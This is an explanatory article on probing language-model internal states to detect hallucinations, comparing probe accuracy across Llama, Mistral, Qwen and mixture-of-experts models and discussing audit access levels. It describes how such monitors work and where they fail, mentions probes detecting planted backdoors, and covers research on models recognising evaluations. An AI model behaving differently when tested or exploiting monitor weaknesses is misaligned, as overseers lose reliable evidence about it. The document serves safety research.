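# Comparing internal-state signals across language models, and the limits of white-box access to closed models

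## Internal states, probes and levels of access

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, appends one, and repeats until the answer is complete. In the process it produces hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, its internal states (also called activations or hidden states). In recent years researchers have tried to use these numbers to detect false, deceptive or unsafe answers, including those whose wording shows no sign of the problem. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes an internal state as input and returns a probability.

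Who can use this tool depends on the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that define it, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and record its internal states. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, outsiders see only what the product or its API (the interface other programs use to send requests) returns, which is mostly text.

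### From a question to an answer

Before a language model processes the question "What is the capital of Australia?", software splits it into about seven tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, the model's successive processing steps.

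Llama 2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, and each of its layers does two things. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

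h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so the vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers have contributed. That vector, at one layer and for one token, is an internal state. Seven tokens and 32 layers make 224 of them, or 917,504 numbers, before the model has produced a word.

The model uses the last layer's state at the last token, a list of thousands of numbers, to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In an invented example, "Canberra" gets 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.35. Some APIs return such values as log-probabilities, here −0.60 and −1.05. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, about one user in three would see "Sydney". The software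 appends the chosen token and runs the computation again for the next one.

### How a probe works

In its simplest form a probe is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is an internal state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a number between 0 and 1.

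Suppose p stands for the probability that an answer is false, and suppose a toy model whose states have three numbers instead of 4,096. Let w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = 0.1. An answer with the state h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) gives

w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) ≈ 0.65.

Another answer, with the state (−1.0, 1.0, 1.5), gives −2.0 and a probability of about 0.12. According to this probe, the first answer is probably false and the second is probably true.

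The vector w can be thought of as a direction in space, and p depends only on a state's position along it. Adding (5, −8, 0) to the first state changes it drastically but leaves p at 0.65, because 0.8 × 5 and 0.5 × (−8) cancel. Using a linear probe therefore means assuming that the property of interest lies along a straight line. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that this is true of some concepts and false of others. Researchers who doubt the assumption replace the formula with a small neural network, which has a drawback discussed below.

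To train a probe, researchers first collect answers from the model and mark each as true or false. Doing this by hand is slow, so many automate it. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2-7B answer questions about short passages, then had Mistral-7B-Instruct judge whether the passage supported each answer. This takes little effort, but the probe will also learn any systematic mistakes the judge makes.

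Researchers must also choose which states to use. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved every layer for up to 96 tokens of each answer, or about 12.6 million numbers (25 megabytes) per answer. Most probes use only one layer and one token, often the last, because attention can give it information from all the earlier tokens. Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from training data to model outputs, compared layers and kept the one that scored best on a development set of examples held out from training.

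To fit w and b, the computer compares p with the label y (1 for true, 0 for false) and calculates a penalty of −ln(p) if y = 1 or −ln(1 − p) if y = 0. For the first toy answer, the penalty is 0.44 if the answer is false and 1.04 if it is true. The computer then makes small adjustments to w and b, repeated over thousands of examples, to lower the average penalty, without changing the language model.

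The final score has to come from a third set of answers, not used to fit the probe or choose the layer, because the layer that scores best out of 32 on any one set does so partly by luck. Ideally, the test answers also cover different subjects, because a probe can score well on familiar ones by learning the subject matter instead of the internal state it is meant to detect.

Supervised probes for truthfulness go back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the internal states of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, as the models processed true and false statements on six topics. They tested it each time on the topic left out of training. It labelled 83% of statements correctly for Llama 2 and 71% for OPT when using OPT's 20th layer, compared with 64% when using OPT's last layer.

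### Scoring a probe: AUROC

A detector's accuracy depends on the score threshold for flagging a case. Most papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a probe gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three true answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

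AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83, but a monitor that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. When false answers are rare, a detector can also raise more wrong alarms than correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are false, a detector that catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones raises 90 correct alarms and 495 wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.95 in a paper describes only how well a detector ranks answers on a particular test set, which matters when comparing models.

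### Decodable is not the same as used

A high AUROC shows that the internal states contain information that separates false answers from true ones, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A probe may also be detecting something other than the property it was trained to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed only because the states identify the word and most words belong to only one category. Truthfulness probes have had the same problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general.

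In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for one version of this worry, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the real task gives 85% and the random one 52%, the difference of 33 points suggests that the states encode something. If the random task gives 80%, the probe is flexible enough to fit nearly anything, and its 85% on the real task is weak evidence about the states. The small neural network mentioned above is more prone to this problem than a simpler probe, which is why Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works.

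To find out whether the model uses what the probe has found, one has to interfere with it. In amnesic probing, a researcher deletes the component of the state that lies along w,

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w

and watches whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy example this turns (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) into roughly (1.83, −1.11, 0.76), for which w·h′ is zero; after the same operation every state gets the same uninformative 0.52 from the probe. If the model's answers now change, that is evidence of use (provided the deletion hasn't damaged something else on the way). If they don't, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information in another form. A related method, activation patching, copies the component from one input's state into another's to see whether the output follows.

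A failed probe is also hard to interpret. A score near 0.5 may mean that the information is absent, that it is somewhere the probe didn't look, or that it is in a form the probe can't fit. Probing also requires someone to think of the property beforehand, which Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts among the method's built-in limits.

All this matters less for a safety monitor than for a theory of how the model works. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Simple linear detectors distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, and nobody had to establish what role the direction played. Still, Barez and colleagues endorse probes for uses such as early detection and triage, but not for judging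 a model's safety from the probe results.

### Families and architectures

Comparisons between models mix up model family and architecture. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma. An architecture is a structural design. In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for every token. *Hy3-preview*, a Hugging Face documentation page, describes a recent example from Tencent. The model's first layer is dense, and each later layer has 192 experts, of which the router picks 8 by default, plus one that is always active. State-space models are another architecture, which replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size.

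Model families and architectures don't correspond one to one. Llama 2-7B and Mistral 7B are both dense transformers, so a difference between them in probe accuracy probably has more to do with training than with architecture. The Qwen family includes both dense models and mixtures of experts. A finding that "Llama beats Qwen" doesn't show whether data, size, training method or architecture is responsible. Architectures also differ in finer ways. Barez and colleagues note, for instance, that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use different forms of attention.

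### Levels of access

All of this assumes that the researcher has access to h. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access. The table follows that paper's scheme, with a column for probing.

| Access | What it exposes | Methods it permits | Probing? |
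|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, manual attacks, attacks developed on another model and tried on this one | No |
| Grey-box | Part of the computation, such as token probabilities, input embeddings or selected internal states | All of the above, plus attacks and confidence measures that draw on probabilities | Only if the part includes internal states |
| White-box | Weights, internal states, gradients, architecture | All of the above, plus gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning, amnesic probing and patching | Yes |
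| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on data and development methods, better-aimed tests | Not by itself |

The grey-box row is troublesome because sources define this level of access differently. Casper and colleagues' definition can include neuron activations, but their list of techniques rules out interpretability work at this level, apparently because they take access to probabilities as the common case. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classifies hidden activations as grey-box, and it allows that black-box evaluators sometimes see the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies the chain of thought as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-,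 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as logs, prompts and records of tool use without any internals, and limits activation probing to white-box access. To tell whether an auditor with "grey-box access" could run a probe, one therefore has to know which signals the developer provided.

Auditors can do white-box work without being given the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which auditors run whatever analyses they like through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A probe would work under this arrangement, since it needs access only to the model's internal states.

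Black-box tests work on any model whatever its design, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. But they don't supply h, the internal state that the formula needs. Two quite different internal states, one with a p of 0.65 and the other with 0.12, can both make "Sydney" the most probable next word, so the user sees the same word in both cases. Log-probabilities help only a little. They reflect the last layer at one position, after its conversion into scores, and Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from OPT well before the last layer. Charnock and colleagues mention that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details such as a closed model's hidden dimension, but this gives only the number of values in h, not the values themselves at layer 20.

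A user can get h from an open-weight model with one setting, which makes the standard software library return the hidden states of every layer, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documents. The commercial services that run the most powerful models let outsiders send a query and observe the output, sometimes with its probability, according to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). The models' developers can access every internal state on their own machines, and some developers run probes there.

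## Probe accuracy compared across open-weight models

Several groups have run the same probe on open-weight models of about the same size, which should show whether some model families carry clearer signs of falsehood in their internal states than others. They mostly used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights (written 7B and 8B). When all the models read the same prewritten answers, the probe scores almost the same on all three families. The gaps are wider when each model writes its own answers, but the models also make different kinds of errors at different rates, and nobody has cleanly separated these effects from the effect of model family.

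Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of factual answers and hallucinated ones, which are fluent but false or unsupported. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, while HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial consist of conversational replies. All the answers came from the datasets rather than from the models being tested. Each model processed the answers, and the researchers recorded its internal state at the last token. All three models received the same text with the same labels, which removes many of the usual reasons to distrust a comparison.

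### The mean shift

Lee and colleagues wanted to know what exactly a probe picks up. They averaged the internal states of all the factual answers (μ0) and of all the hallucinated ones (μ1), and took the difference:

δ = μ1 − μ0

They call this vector the mean shift, δ. Suppose the factual answers in the toy model with three-number states average (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) and the hallucinated ones average (1.5, 0.0, 0.5). Then δ = (1.0, −1.0, −0.5), and the dot product h·δ scores any new answer with state h. The two toy answers from the previous section, with states (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and (−1.0, 1.0, 1.5), score 2.75 and −2.75, so the first looks more like a hallucination.

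This crude score, which needs no fitting beyond two averages, reached a mean AUROC of 0.834 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Logistic regression, the simple probe described earlier, reached 0.928 using the whole state. But with about 4,000 weights, it can fit coincidences in the training answers. L2 regularisation counters this by adding a term proportional to w·w to the penalty, which discourages large weights. The regularised probe reached 0.952, and a small neural network came within 0.002 of it in every combination.

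δ alone falls short of 0.952 because it treats every entry of the state alike, although some entries are noisier than others and many rise and fall together. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, corrects for this, and a version suited to long vectors scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. Most of the better probe's advantage therefore comes from a better estimate of how the entries vary, and there is little sign that the boundary between factual and hallucinated answers is curved.

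Lee and colleagues also deleted δ from every state, using the same operation as in amnesic probing, and detection fell to chance (0.499). They read this as proof that the mean shift is necessary, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because for a linear probe the result follows from the algebra. Once δ is gone, the two groups of training answers have identical averages, and the logistic regression that fits them best has all its weights at zero. The same would happen with any property. Better evidence that the signal is simple comes from the 0.834 achieved with δ alone and from an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. In that experiment, pushing the states along δ made the model's choices on TruthfulQA less truthful and removing δ made them more truthful, which suggests that the model uses the direction, at least in that case.

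### Families, datasets and sizes

The AUROC of the regularised probe, at the best layer for each combination, was as follows.

| Base model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Mean | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

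The largest AUROC gap between model families on any dataset is 0.006, while a single model's AUROC varies by 0.018 to 0.026 between datasets. Even the 0.006 gap may be noise, because an AUROC of 0.94 on the 4,135 TruthfulQA examples has a standard error of about 0.004 by the usual approximation, assuming roughly half of the examples are false.

The direction δ also differs between datasets, which the scores do not show. The cosine between the δ of one dataset and the δ of another averaged between 0.10 and 0.13, depending on the model, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. For two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, it was about 0.85. In all three families, the "hallucinated" direction for trick questions is therefore nearly perpendicular to the one for dialogue replies. Even with 500 examples from the new dataset to adjust to, probes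 for Mistral averaged only 0.703 on it, against 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

Size matters more than family. Lee and colleagues repeated the measurement on 25 models from 0.5B to 70B. Here are the results for two families, in versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.890 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
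| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |

On TruthfulQA, Llama gains 0.089 between 1B and 70B, about fifteen times the largest gap between families in the first table. The paper describes the rise as monotonic, which is a little too strong, because on HaluEval-Dialogue the 70B Llama scores below the 8B one, and Qwen2.5 drops between 14B and 32B. Most of the gain comes below about 14B, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is untested in models of 400B or more.

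The ranking of model families also changes with the model version. Among the base models (those without instruction training), Qwen scores highest on TruthfulQA and Llama lowest. Among the instruction-trained models, Llama scores highest, followed by Mistral and then Qwen. Llama-2-Chat 7B scores 0.936 on TruthfulQA, so two generations of Llama at nearly the same size differ by 0.017. That is more than the difference between Llama-3.1 and its competitors.

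A second study found much the same result, with one exception. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested instruction-trained models from the same three families, compressing each weight to 4 bits so that everything fitted on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Linear probes scored between 0.904 and 0.915 on TruthfulQA and between 0.997 and 0.998 on HaluEval-QA. On FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, they scored 0.921 for Qwen, 0.955 for Llama and 0.960 for Mistral. Each test set contained only 80 items (a fifth of 400), which puts the standard error of each score at 0.02 to 0.03, so it would take a larger test to tell whether Qwen's lower score reflects a real weakness.

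### Where the signal peaks

The model families differ more visibly in which layer gives the best probe accuracy than in the accuracy itself. The table gives the best layer for a linear probe and its position as a share of total depth.

| Study and dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 14 (44%) | 16 (50%) | 18 (64%) |
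| Lee and colleagues, HaluEval-Dialogue | 12 (38%) | 14 (44%) | 18 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues, FaithDial | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 18 (64%) |
| Aiersilan, TruthfulQA | 13 (41%) | 16 (50%) | 19 (68%) |
| Aiersilan, HaluEval-QA | 15 (47%) | 18 (56%) | 19 (68%) |
| Aiersilan, FEVER | 17 (53%) | 14 (44%) | 20 (71%) |

Qwen's probe accuracy peaks at a later layer than Llama's or Mistral's in every row. Across linear and small neural network probes, Aiersilan found that the best layers were 13–18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and 19–25 of 28 for Qwen. Two studies with different model versions, datasets and numerical precision found this later peak, so the difference is probably real. The cause is unclear because Qwen2.5-7B differs from the other two models in depth, width and training.

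The exact best layer matters less than the table suggests, because neighbouring layers score nearly as well. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 all score above 0.93 in the tests of Lee and colleagues. Aiersilan estimates that using layer 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen on every dataset would lower scores by at most 0.02. Always using the last layer causes a larger drop. Averaged over the three families, Lee and colleagues got 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle one and 0.918 at the last. The loss from using the last layer is ten times the difference between the best and worst family averages, so a study that used the same layer number for all models could easily produce a family ranking that reflects only the choice of layer.

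### Supplied answers and a model's own answers

All these results concern answers that the model read, but a monitor would have to judge answers that the model wrote. The model may represent the two quite differently, so a direction that separates good answers from bad in one case may not do so in the other.

Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether the mean-shift direction (δ) computed from supplied answers also works on answers the model writes itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, giving 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. The direction scored 0.477 on these, slightly worse than guessing, and was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers (cosine −0.095). The paper compares the 0.477 with the full probe's 0.943 on supplied answers. A fairer baseline is the score of δ alone, which was 0.815 for the base version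 of the model on the same dataset. Even against that baseline, the direction failed completely on the model's own answers, where its score fell to chance.

A probe trained from the start on a model's own answers can find a signal about the model's errors in its internal states. In the pilot, the transfer failed, but that doesn't show that the signal is absent. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained such probes for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper is mainly about Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but its English results are useful for comparing model families. Each model answered 1,190 English questions about short passages. A linear probe then read the internal state either at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, or at the last token of the answer.

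| Model | Answers labelled faithful | AUROC, end of prompt | AUROC, end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.837 |

Before the answer, probe AUROC is nearly the same across the families. After it, Mistral's is 0.083 higher than Llama's, a far larger gap than any on supplied answers. But Mistral also made almost three times as many errors, roughly 465 against Llama's 160. Although AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common errors are, Mistral's probe had many more errors to learn from, and a weaker model's errors may be easier to spot because it also fails on easy questions.

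The labels could contribute too. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores about 0.3 and counts as a hallucination. A wordy model therefore has more correct answers labelled as hallucinations, and a probe can predict those labels by detecting wordiness. The results don't show whether this happened with Mistral, and a comparison that relies on overlap can't rule it out.

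The imbalance is extreme in Hindi, where only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 answers counted as faithful. The probe at the end of the answer scored 0.990, but Singh warns that such an estimate is noisy and possibly too optimistic. The score is therefore weak evidence that Mistral's internal states are most informative in Hindi, the language it handles worst.

Probes can also score much lower than these when they judge answers the model wrote itself. In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer TruthfulQA questions and trained the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. It scored between 0.639 and 0.665, depending on how closely an answer had to match the reference to count as correct. Lee and colleagues report 0.936 for the same model on supplied TruthfulQA answers. Not all of the difference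 comes from who wrote the answers, since Zhang and colleagues trained on only the first fifth of the questions, tested on later ones from other categories, and used the last layer. Still, a score such as 0.94 on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the answers.

When a dataset supplies the answers, the bad ones may differ from the good ones in style. The wrong answers in HaluEval, for instance, were written by GPT-style models. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.610 on their datasets, so length can't explain their results. But Aiersilan found that on HaluEval-QA, a simple measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention scored between 0.866 and 0.941 in the first layer. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the accompanying passage supports the answer. If so, the dataset partly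 tests whether the answer matches the wording of the passage, which a model can detect before it has processed much of the meaning. The signal was much weaker on datasets without such a passage.

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, also compared probes on models' own answers. They trained linear probes on summaries of the attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, instead of on internal states. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3-32B on two question sets, TruthfulQA and NQ-Open (real questions from Google Search), at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The Llama probe scored highest on TruthfulQA at low temperature, with 0.853, and the Phi-4 probe scored highest in the other three conditions, with 0.820 to 0.845. The Mistral and Qwen probes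 each scored lowest in two conditions, so Qwen's larger size evidently didn't help here.

The models' attention patterns during hallucination also differed. Attention became more diffuse than usual in Llama and Mistral, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B each token attended more to itself. Few other findings suggest that errors look different inside different model families, and this one would explain why one summary of attention works better on some models than on others. But Phi-4 has about twice as many weights as the Llama and Mistral models, and Jalilifard and colleagues say they can't tell whether size or design is responsible.

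### What makes a fair comparison hard

Giving every model the same answers allows a clean comparison of probes, but it doesn't measure quite what a monitor needs. If the models write their own answers instead, error rates and labels differ between models, which complicates the comparison. Both methods also have several other problems.

Probes differ in size across models because the internal states they read differ in length. The states have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The differences are larger within a family. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses Qwen2.5 models to check text from other models, lists 2,048 numbers for the 3B version and 5,120 for the 14B version. Some of the apparent benefit of model size could therefore come from giving the probe more inputs. *Grounding Probes* limits this effect by compressing each state to its k main components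 before fitting, which leaves k + 1 free parameters whatever the model's width. Lee and colleagues don't equalise widths, but they show that a probe restricted to 200 well-chosen entries, about 5% of the state, keeps 98.3% of its AUROC, so extra width may not add very much.

On instruction-trained models, changing the regularisation strength raised the average score at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. That increase is several times the gap between model families, and a single setting may not suit every model equally well.

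Picking the best-scoring layer favours deeper models because they have more layers that could score well by chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the largest models have about 80. When Lee and colleagues used a stricter procedure that kept layer selection separate from testing, scores changed by at most 0.010. They call this negligible, which it is for their purpose, but 0.010 is larger than any difference between model families in their main table.

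Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, also differ between model families. The last token of an answer may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another, so a probe that reads only that token isn't reading the same thing in both. *Grounding Probes* averages over all the tokens of the answer, which makes the result depend less on where a single split falls.

The prompt also affects the comparison. Singh first tried one plain format for all three models, but they continued writing the document instead of answering, so Singh then gave each model the format it had been trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of wording on Llama-2-7B-Chat by asking about each statement in ten different ways, such as whether it accurately reflects the truth. A simple mean-direction probe, trained on one topic and tested on others, labelled 56% of the statements correctly without a question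 and between 69% and 77% with one. A wording that suits one model family could therefore raise that family's ranking.

When probes are tested on a model's own answers, those answers must be labeled right or wrong, and automatic judges make mistakes at different rates for different models. In a manual check of 100 prompts, Jalilifard and colleagues found that GPT-4 had correctly judged 92% of Llama's answers but only 87% of Qwen3-32B's. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, some of Qwen's low scores reflect bad labels, since even a perfect probe is marked wrong when the judge's label is wrong.

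Singh proposes testing on subsamples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and reporting confidence intervals. The test would be reasonably fair if it also had equal probe sizes, separate data for choosing the layer and a check of the judge for each model. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions.

### Architectures other than the dense transformer

Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 are all dense transformers, so the comparisons so far provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices of experts can be recorded as additional signals. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used these choices to detect hallucinations in two such models, OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts per layer) and Google's Gemma-4-26B (128 experts plus one shared). Both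 route each token to 8 experts. The models generated their own answers, and another language model labelled them.

One signal, the Gini impurity, measures how evenly the model spreads its work over the experts. It is 1 − Σu², where u is each expert's share of the work. It equals 0.75 when four experts each do a quarter of the work, and about 0.06 when one of them does 97%. Another signal, router entropy, is high when the router gives similar probabilities to many experts. The table shows how well individual signals, and a classifier trained on all of them, ranked whole answers on average over five datasets.

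| Signal | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of internal states (available in any transformer) | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Evenness of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Similarity of the experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| All signals combined | 0.882 | 0.912 |

No single signal works well in both models. Evenness of expert use is useful in Gemma but weak in OLMoE, while the spread of internal states works better in OLMoE. Router entropy scores 0.327 in Gemma, which means that hallucinated answers usually had lower entropy, the opposite of the expected pattern. Combining the signals brings the two models' scores within 0.03 of each other.

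This study includes no dense model, so it can't show whether a mixture of experts reveals more than a dense one. The closest comparison is with HaluNet, a rival detector that uses only token probabilities and internal states. HaluNet scored 0.851 on OLMoE and 0.901 on Gemma, and the combined classifier scored 0.031 and 0.011 higher. This suggests that the routing signals help a little, though the two detectors also process their inputs differently.

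There is even less evidence for state-space models and hybrids, because published comparisons of this kind seem to cover only transformers. State-space models have no attention weights to analyse, and there is no good reason to assume that a probe would detect the same signal at the same relative depth as in a transformer.

### Another signal: awareness of being tested

Besides falsehood, researchers have probed for evaluation awareness across model families, meaning information in the internal states that distinguishes a test from real use. This matters for safety because test results are misleading if a model behaves better when it is being tested.

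*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built its probes with a method that closely resembles the mean shift. It subtracted the average state on prompts from deployment from the average state on prompts from tests, and used the difference as a probe. Six training datasets and an 80-layer model gave 480 probes, and the study kept the best one for each dataset. It compared these with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, to check whether the probes had learned only surface features of tests.

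*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to four model families. Probes worked better on larger models. AUROC followed a power law, so multiplying model size by a fixed factor multiplied AUROC by a fixed factor. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the power law can hold only over a limited range of sizes. Differences between families were minor, and the study concludes that size matters more than family, as Lee and colleagues found for hallucinations.

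The best layer to probe may also change with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for every layer of 11 models from 203 pairs of test and deployment prompts. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the relative depth of the signal shifted with model size. Llama 3.2 didn't show this, but the study included only its 1B and 3B versions, which are too close in size to reveal much of a trend. If hallucination signals behave the same way, the late peak in Qwen2.5-7B may not hold for larger Qwen models, and a layer chosen on a small model would need rechecking on a larger one.

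## What internal states reveal beyond a model's outputs

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much white-box access helps in judging whether a model's answer is correct. Someone who can't read the model's internal states may still see the answer's probability, or can ask the model whether the answer is correct. If either method works as well as a probe, white-box access adds nothing for this purpose.

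In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal states with their outputs on questions about obscure facts. A probe of the internal states ranked candidate answers better than every output-based score they tried, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. Some of it may exist because they trained the probe on labelled answers but did not train the output-based scores.

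### Knowledge as a ranking

The usual way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it and check the answer. The result then depends on the wording of the question and, with random drawing of tokens, on luck. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many candidate answers to the same question and check whether the correct ones score higher than the incorrect ones. Their measure of knowledge is

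K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

This is nearly the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. K is then averaged over the questions. Recognising easy questions doesn't raise a probe's score, because each comparison is between candidate answers to the same question.

K always depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and they tried three of these:

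- Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, given the question.
- Length-normalised probability is the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, which keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long.
- P(True) comes from a new prompt that contains the question and a proposed answer and tells the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when "A" and "B" are the only options.

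The internal score is the output of a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and the answer. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the probe's average K exceeds that of the best external score.

Suppose a model has five candidate answers to the question about Australia's capital, two correct and three incorrect. The numbers are invented.

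| Answer | Tokens | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The city of Canberra (correct) | 4 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

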